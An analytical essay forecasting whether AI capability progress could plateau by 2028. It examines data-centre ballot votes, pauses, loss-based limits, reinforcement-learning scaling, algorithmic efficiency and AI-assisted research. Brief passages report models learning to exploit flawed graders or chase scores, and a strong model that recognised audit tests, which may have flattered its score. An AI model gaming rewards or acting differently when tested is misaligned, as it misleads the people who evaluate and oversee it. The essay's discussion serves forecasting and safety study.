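Local opposition could slow construction even if the money is available. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, and data centres lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned sites using more than 25 MW, about a fortieth of New Carlisle's capacity, and five that banned data centres outright. Voters worried about noise and about how much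 electricity, water and land the sites use.

These votes will have little effect on compute in 2027. They apply only to the places that held them, some in Illinois were only advisory, and developers can look elsewhere. State governments could have a much larger effect. In a poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas, where OpenAI has its Abilene site, has elected a governor who called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator wants to end its sales tax exemption for data centres, which may be worth $3.3 billion. If several large states stopped approving new sites in 2027, they would reduce the compute available from late 2028 onwards. That could contribute to a slowdown in 2029 but would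 come too late to cause a plateau in the next two years.

### Slowing down by choice

Developers could also choose to stop making progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main aims are to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay.

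Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it slows progress only a little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the January run can begin with whatever they have learned since November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

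Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is shorter than a six-week delay, but it applies again with every model. Lifland's group estimates that if the wait continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The group stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain.

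None of these measures would come close to causing a plateau. At 14 points a year on the ECI, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 points. A year's gain would fall to 3.5 points only if all the leading companies lost nine months of progress in the same year, because the best model from any company sets the record.

### A limit on loss

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that several companies should share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Progress would be flat while companies worked on safeguards and steep once they were allowed to continue. A flat period would count as a plateau only if the safeguards took about a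 year or more.

Pachocki suggests basing a limit on pretraining loss, alongside other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's objections: a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and companies could spend the time before it was lifted finding better ways to train models.

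A company might also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Less obviously, a model could give a probability of 10^−100 to one token in every thousand, which would raise its average loss by 0.23, more than the entire improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The company could then remove the defect with a little further training. Larsen and colleagues would therefore have auditors inspect the training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities.

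They are less worried about comparing companies, and think a third party could easily create a shared test set. Ivanov's results support this. He measured the loss of open models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and his estimate barely depended on which of these he used.

A more serious problem is that loss doesn't measure improvements from later training. If Ivanov's estimate for open models, about half the usual pace, applied to the leading companies, a perfectly enforced limit would reduce progress from 14 points a year to about 7. At 35%, the bottom of his 95% interval, progress would be 4.9 points a year, still above the threshold for a plateau. Progress might be slower if improvements after pretraining depend on better base models. But Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone.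 They still favour a limit on loss if an independent body enforces it, but would also restrict research into better pretraining algorithms.

### What governments can hold back

Governments can already delay model releases. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

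A longer ban could keep public benchmark scores flat while it lasted. It would not stop companies from improving models internally and using them for research, though lost sales would leave less money for the next model. Amodei proposes letting the government block internal training and use as well as commercial release, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure a model's risks well enough to settle them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, backs Amodei's view that states should be free to regulate more strictly than the federal government. This would give several more authorities the chance to slow development.

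### What companies and countries would have to agree

To produce a real plateau, an agreement would have to restrict all improvements in capability. Companies would still make gains through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning if it restricted only pretraining, and they would continue in private if it restricted only releases. It would also have to apply to every developer near the frontier and last most of a year. Outsiders would need enough access to check compliance, and each company would have to believe the checks worked, because it would lose customers if it stopped alone.

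China is the hardest part of a deliberate halt. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans stopped, the best score could stay flat for about that long, until a Chinese model passed it. A shortage of chips might delay that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But the American models would no longer be improving, and a Chinese developer could catch up through better methods as well as more chips.

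Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. American developers have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish common safety standards, but have not settled on a measure or a limit. To produce a plateau by the end of 2028, they would have to agree on both and stop by the end of 2027, and China would probably have to join them. That seems unlikely without an accident serious enough to change minds in both countries.

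## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning (RL) and the long reasoning it produces. Developers had used little of either before 2024, so they could increase both very quickly at first. Whether they can keep up that pace until the end of 2028 is less clear.

### Learning from checked answers

Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify each answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In each attempt, it writes up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then a solution. A program then gives the attempt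 a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Next, the software compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. It then repeats this with other problems for thousands of steps. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

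A model can learn to reason through RL without being shown how. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it often can't solve a hard problem in the single pass before it starts to answer. If it writes down intermediate results, later tokens can build on them. Attempts in which the model happens to split the problem into parts, check a result or drop a bad approach succeed more often, so RL makes those habits more common. The reward depends only on the final answer, so there is no penalty for writing more. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off very long attempts because they made training unstable.

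### From GPT-4o to o3

The best evidence of how much RL can add comes from comparing GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the ECI and o3 scores 149. Epoch AI's own index shows a similar gap, from 128.8 to 147.1. At 14 points a year, these gaps equal 16 to 19 months of progress.

Other companies' models show smaller jumps of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, 机器之心 reports, and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Most of that gain came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came out only 25 days after DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base, and scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

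RL may not account for the whole gain. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI combined RL on automatically graded problems with further training on high-quality data. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o also mixes the effects of better training and more computation per answer, because only o3 reasons at length. These effects are hard to separate, since long reasoning is much less useful in a model that has not learned to do it well.

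Most of the 22 points came with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, which scored 142.5, or 15.5 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues, and gained another 6.5 points, or 4.4 on Epoch AI's index.

### A cheap start

RL compute could grow this fast because it began as a tiny share of the total. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The table shows how total training compute changes if a developer starts at that share and repeatedly multiplies RL compute by ten while pretraining compute stays the same.

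| RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.75% | 1.04 | – |
| 10× | 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.3× |
| 100× | 375% | 4.75 | 3.5× |
| 1,000× | 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1× |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total cost by a third, while the third raises it almost tenfold. xAI had reached the middle of this range by July 2025, since it spent similar amounts of compute on pretraining and RL for Grok 4, according to a comment in the thread *tdko's Shortform*. From about that point, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total budget, unless developers move compute from other uses.

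Toby Ord makes this argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He estimates that RL training had grown about a millionfold by October 2025, and that this growth at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody can afford. On this view, the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time catch-up (once per company, in nostalgebraist's version).

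Ord also estimates, largely from charts that OpenAI published for o1, that using 10,000 times as much RL compute raises scores about as much as using 100 times as much inference compute. A gain that takes 100 times the pretraining compute would take roughly 1,000 times the inference compute, or 1,000,000 times the RL compute. If those ratios hold over smaller ranges, ten times as much RL has the same effect as only about 2.2 times as much pretraining. His estimates are based on few models and mostly on mathematics, but the small gain from o1 to o3 is consistent with them.

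Part of the reason is how little a model learns from each attempt, a problem that Ord takes up in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. If the chance of success is p, it carries

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

which is 1 bit when p is 50% but only 0.29 when p is 5%. An attempt in Khatri and colleagues' standard setup could run to 14,336 tokens. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. With a loss of 0.76, about GPT-6.2 Astra's on OpenAI's code, that comes to 1.1 bits a token, or nearly 16,000 bits for a text of that length. An agent that works through a million tokens before anyone checks the result still gets one bit.

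The ratio exaggerates RL's weakness, though, because some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model could learn from a page of code concerns variable names and the wording of comments. One bit about whether a proof strategy works can matter far more. DeepSeek could hardly have gained several points from a few percent more compute if all bits were equally useful.

### Curves with a ceiling

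Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with RL compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, this formula fitted the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

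In one set of runs, Khatri and colleagues estimated B at about 2 for their best recipe, ScaleRL. With that value, a run achieves 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice as much compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. So once a run has passed its midpoint, ten times more compute yields nearly all the remaining gain. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61, give or take 0.02.

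Several changes raise the ceiling:

- A larger model helps most, in the judgment of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Meta's Llama 4 Scout beat the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute.
- Longer reasoning slows learning at first but leads to better final scores. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from 14,000 tokens to 32,000.
- Larger batches, meaning more attempts before each adjustment of the weights, also start slowly and end higher.
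- Calculating the last layer's output more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe, because rounding errors had been distorting the training signal.
- A better rule for turning rewards into adjustments helped, as did dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any curve that plots one must eventually flatten. The ceiling on such a curve applies only to one model on one set of problems. A developer whose training run has levelled off can start a new curve by switching to harder problems or a stronger base model, although each new curve costs money and someone has to supply the problems.

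It is also hard to tell where a given run is on its curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the curve usually flattens only far beyond the compute that most runs use. Before that point, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with the same gain for every doubling of compute, fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. Extrapolations in mathematics were reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and they varied more in coding and planning. So the fitted curves do not show how close the leading companies are to a ceiling, and neither did the sigmoids that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons.

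### New ability or better aim

A deeper objection is that RL may only help a model find solutions that its base could already produce. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

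pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with RL did better than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already find, and that this narrows the range of problems it can solve.

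An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the RL model never solves the second.

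One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Many mathematics tests have short numerical answers, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the RL model stayed ahead of its base model even at large k. The objection is weaker for programming, where a good set of tests is hard to pass by luck.

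Others reply that the RL runs in such studies were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The trained model produced solution strategies that the base model had not shown, and it rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

The distinction between new ability and more reliable use of existing ability also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but the improvement counts as new ability in a forecast of what models can do, because in practice users could not have got the full solution before.

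Yue and colleagues' result does imply that RL depends on the base model. Raschka's description of post-training as access to knowledge from pretraining implies the same, as does Khatri and colleagues' finding that model size affects RL's performance ceiling. The falling pretraining losses of 2026 should therefore have given RL stronger base models to train. If pretraining stalled again, RL could keep extracting ability from the same base model for a while, with smaller gains each time.

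### Paying for longer answers

A developer can also improve results without further training by using more compute on each task. On hard problems, scores tend to rise by a similar amount for every tenfold increase in inference compute, until they level off. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that it had increased both RL compute and reasoning at inference by about another factor of ten, and that performance was still improving.

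Repeated attempts work best when a checker can pick out the right one. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, though 100 attempts use 100 times as much compute as one. Without a checker, software can choose the most common answer, but that helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Parallel agents can try different approaches or divide up a project. A hundred agents may finish in an hour what would take one agent four days, but they use at least as much compute and need a way to combine their work.

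The cost of longer reasoning recurs with every task, unlike the cost of training. Going from 50 to 50,000 tokens per answer was a thousandfold increase. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.5, the longer answer costs $1.25. Another thousandfold increase would bring it to $1,250. People might pay that for a week of engineering but not for help with an email, so longer reasoning has much less room to grow on everyday tasks than it had in 2024.

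This is why some people worry that companies have achieved recent progress through unsustainable spending. If models complete longer tasks only because they use far more tokens, further increases in the time horizon will have little practical value once a model costs more than the person it replaces. Ord has argued that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people do.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable inference scaling, citing inference costs on METR's tasks. A commenter on its blog proposed checking whether costs double faster than horizons do. Rising cost per task is unsustainable only if it outpaces the value of the work. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a two-hour task costs $200 and a week's work $4,000. If a model costs $20 for the first and $400 for the second, its cost per task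 has risen 20-fold but is still a tenth of the engineer's price for each.

Two other results support Redwood's view. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, GPT-4o's horizon levelled off at around ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5's exceeded two hours, so more inference could not have made GPT-4o match GPT-5. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched Sonnet's best score on a set of programming tasks with 76% fewer tokens. Opus costs 1.7 times as much per token, so achieving the same score cost about 60% less.

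These comparisons are from 2025, and inference may have come to play a larger role since then. They show that newer models get more from each token, so the gains did not come only from companies spending more on inference. The limit is more likely to affect records set with very large budgets than the ordinary use of new models.

### Tasks without a right answer

RL needs a reward, and much valuable work has no answer that a program can check. It takes judgment to decide whether a legal brief is persuasive or a research plan is promising. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived, but it warns that progress on tasks like these may not have. METR's November 2026 results support that warning, since models designed no evaluations that its staff found useful.

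Gains don't spread evenly, even among tasks with clear results. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was rated only about 1,030 on Maxim Saplin's chess leaderboard for language models, well below a typical club player, despite heavy training in mathematics and programming. This suggests that companies have to train for many skills one by one. The rating is weak evidence of what RL could do for chess, because a game's result is easy to check and a developer could train on it directly.

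The main way to extend RL to work that needs judgment is to have another model grade the output, often using criteria written by experts. Khatri and colleagues name model graders and rewards for intermediate steps as areas for future research. But a grader can make consistent errors, and RL will train the model to exploit them. For example, a model will learn to sound thorough if its grader rewards that. The problem gets worse as a developer uses more compute to train against a flawed grader.

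Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports it, gives some evidence from 2026 that stronger base models generalise better from training that can't cover every case. Anthropic post-trained four models with bases of increasing strength in the same period, then ran automated audits for bad behaviour. The scores, on which lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the weakest base to 2.67 for the strongest. Good behaviour is hard to define or check, so training for it depends on this kind of generalisation. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and the strongest model was also the most likely to recognise a test, which could have improved its score. He also warns that a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and links some recent incidents to faulty training tasks.

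The gains from RL probably extend beyond tasks with checkable answers, but they come more slowly and less reliably there than in mathematics and code. Progress could slow in fields such as law or strategy well before it slows in programming.

### The supply of new tasks

Even in programming, developers need a steady supply of harder problems. A model learns from a problem only when its attempts get different results. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem it solves 90% of the time, all 16 will be right in 19% of cases. At 99%, all 16 will be right in 85% of cases, and most of the compute is wasted. Problems that are far too hard also waste compute, because every attempt fails. The useful problems lie in between, and they get harder as the model improves.

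Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 7,400 steps. Even at their standard 48 problems a step, it would have gone through the whole training set almost seven times. Leading companies need far more variety. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each with a setting such as a software project, tasks to do there, and a way to score the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on human-made training material.

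Software can produce some tasks in bulk, for example by removing a working feature from a program and having the model restore it, with the original tests as the checker. A proof checker can score an attempt at any formally stated theorem. Models can write new tasks too, and those that already write most of a company's code should be able to build many training environments. The hard part is making sure the scoring is right, and carelessly generated tasks can do more harm than good.

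Long tasks are harder to make and also slower to learn from. If an attempt takes ten hours and the developer waits for it before each adjustment, 1,000 adjustments take more than a year. Khatri and colleagues let training run ahead while attempts were still in progress, and found that running eight adjustments ahead worked best. At that setting, the same 1,000 adjustments would take about seven weeks. If each attempt took a week, they would still take more than two years, so developers will have to train on shorter pieces of such tasks and rely on the skills carrying over.

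### Room until the end of 2028

More RL compute will not be enough by itself to prevent a plateau. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with OpenAI's planned capacity, it will be about six times as large after two years. Between o1 and o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute brought 4.4 to 6.5 points, so a sixfold increase would bring about 3.5 to 5, or around 2 points a year. This is below the plateau threshold of 3.5 points a year.

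Developers have done much better than this because their tasks, training methods and use of reasoning have improved along with the compute. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, so its models' scores on Epoch AI's index over that period give a rough idea of what everything after pretraining can achieve.

| Period | Gain in ECI points | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (May to December 2024) | 13.9 | 23 |
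| o1 to o3 (December 2024 to April 2025) | 4.4 | 13 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 (April to December 2025) | 6.2 | 10 |

Each score is uncertain by a point or more, so the last two rates may not differ. But the switch to reasoning clearly raised scores faster than later work did. Scores still rose afterwards at a rate well above zero, and Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year for open models with a fixed base is not far below that rate.

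Even if base models stop improving, it seems reasonable to expect RL and longer reasoning to add 5 to 9 points a year through 2028. That would be slower than the present 14 points a year. The lower end is more likely if good tasks become scarce or investors stop paying for more compute. For the rate to fall to 3.5 points a year, developers would also have to run short of ideas for better tasks and training methods, even though their models can increasingly help produce both.

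## Better algorithms and AI that does AI research

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from better methods rather than more chips, and the same seems to be true of pretraining. If compute grows more slowly, progress will depend even more on how quickly researchers find better methods. AI systems now do part of that research, so they could offset slower growth in compute by helping to improve their successors.

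### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure its growth by how quickly a fixed level of ability comes to need less compute. If a new model matches last year's best model with a sixth of the training compute, efficiency has grown sixfold. "Algorithmic" is a loose term here, because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

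Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate with a simple model:

ability = k · ln(compute) + b

The number k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods. Compute and methods have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so b is the same for all of them and k can be calculated from their differences in ability. The average k was 0.168. They also calculated b for record-setting models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's gain with compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute.

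Epoch AI built the ECI with the same method, so a rise of 0.297 converts to roughly 7 ECI points. If training compute were frozen, better methods alone would therefore add about 7 points a year, which is half the recent pace of progress and twice the 3.5 points a year that mark a plateau.

The estimate could easily be wrong. The Llama 2 family implies that efficiency grows fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range runs from no growth to fiftyfold. The low estimate for progress with frozen compute is a rise in ability of only about 2 points a year.

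Estimates vary with the method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. It estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. This is the rate of catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than setting a record, partly because a developer can train on a stronger model's answers. Whether AI stops improving depends on whether new models keep setting records, so the sixfold estimate is more relevant here.

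### A few large innovations

A few large improvements may account for most of the past gains, although steady growth of sixfold a year suggests many small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues, singles out the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers in 2017 and 2018. It also names a correction in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues used a scaling law to show that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text.

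The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. As an illustration of how this affects measured progress, suppose a new design needs only F^0.9 operations to match an old one that used F. The new design then reduces the operations needed by a factor of F^0.1, which is 100 when F is 10^20 and 250 when F is 10^24. A developer that increases its compute fourfold each year would measure a further 15% gain in efficiency each year, even without new ideas. That yearly gain would stop if compute stopped growing.

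If two changes produced most of the gains, progress from new ideas is also less steady than an annual average suggests, and several years with few gains could follow a large discovery. But the most recent evidence does not look like such a period. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much.

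backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's limit of 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then are worth about three times as much compute. Anthropic's disclosure therefore shows that its methods are very efficient, but not that scale contributed little to its strongest models.

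### When compute slows down

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 24-fold. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold and efficiency keeps its pace, effective compute still grows ninefold. Under Ho and colleagues' model, ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so the pace of progress falls to

ln(9) / ln(24) = 0.69

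of what it was. Progress of 14 points a year would become 9.7. Even with no growth in compute at all, it would be 7.9.

The two inputs in this calculation affect each other, although it treats them as independent. Researchers have to test a new training method on small models and then on larger ones, because many improvements shrink or vanish as models grow. Most ideas fail, and a laboratory with more chips can test more of them, at closer to full scale.

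Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the strongest form of this dependence, in which spending on compute also produces the algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth of horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold, horizons would then grow at ln(1.5) / ln(4), or 29%, of their former pace. On the ECI, the same slowdown would leave growth of about 4.1 points a year, just above a plateau.

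The dispute over algorithms makes the difference between a forecast of 9.7 points and one of 4.1. Past data cannot settle it, because the two inputs grew together throughout the period. Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions also rule out runaway improvement through software alone and leave little room for AI to replace the researchers. If a laboratory could find more algorithms with the same chips, the forecast would move towards 9.7.

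### The feedback loop

AI that does research could have exactly that effect. A standard growth equation shows how:

growth rate of A = c · R / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains as efficiency rises, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

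If research effort grew fourfold a year while efficiency grew at a steady sixfold, then 6^β = 4 and β is about 0.77. Each doubling of efficiency would make the next one take about 1.7 times as much effort, so a laboratory would need ever more effort to keep the same pace.

Now let AI contribute to the effort:

R = E · A^φ

E stands for the people and chips that money buys, and φ for how much better algorithms add to research, for example because the same chips can run more or cleverer AI researchers. Combining the two equations gives

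growth rate of A = c · E · A^(φ − β)

With E fixed, progress accelerates only if φ is greater than β, which on the numbers above means that each doubling of efficiency would have to raise research effort more than 1.7-fold. If φ equals β, progress continues at a constant rate on a fixed budget. If φ is smaller, progress slows, but less than it would have without AI's help. The ratio φ/β measures the loop's strength, and the loop sustains itself when the ratio is 1.

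### What AI already does in the laboratories

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems the company's staff gave it in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly finished the work without needing corrections. Changes in what the staff ask for can also affect the rate in the short term.

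Success on single tasks does not translate directly into faster research. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest as before, output would double, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If agents did three quarters, output would quadruple. Real gains are probably smaller, because people have to check the results and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Uneven ability also limits the gains. If one step in every project still takes a person a week, no project can take less than a week, even if every other step is instant.

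Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled, if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

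Making engineers much faster may do little to speed up overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making them 1.6 times as fast speeds up progress by 15% to 20%. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms also require compute for experiments, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the models are much better at carrying out research than at directing it. In one test, Claude gets a program that trains a small model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

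A more open-ended trial tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. A team of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

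Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. A model judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. The comparison favors the models because Anthropic picked only moments when the person had chosen badly. The results suggest that the models' judgment is improving, but not that it matches a good researcher's.

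### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether this help has sped up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August to late October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use.

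METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio may be higher for Anthropic because its earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

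METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, EconoTimes reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against progress being strictly proportional to compute. It also found that AI working by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

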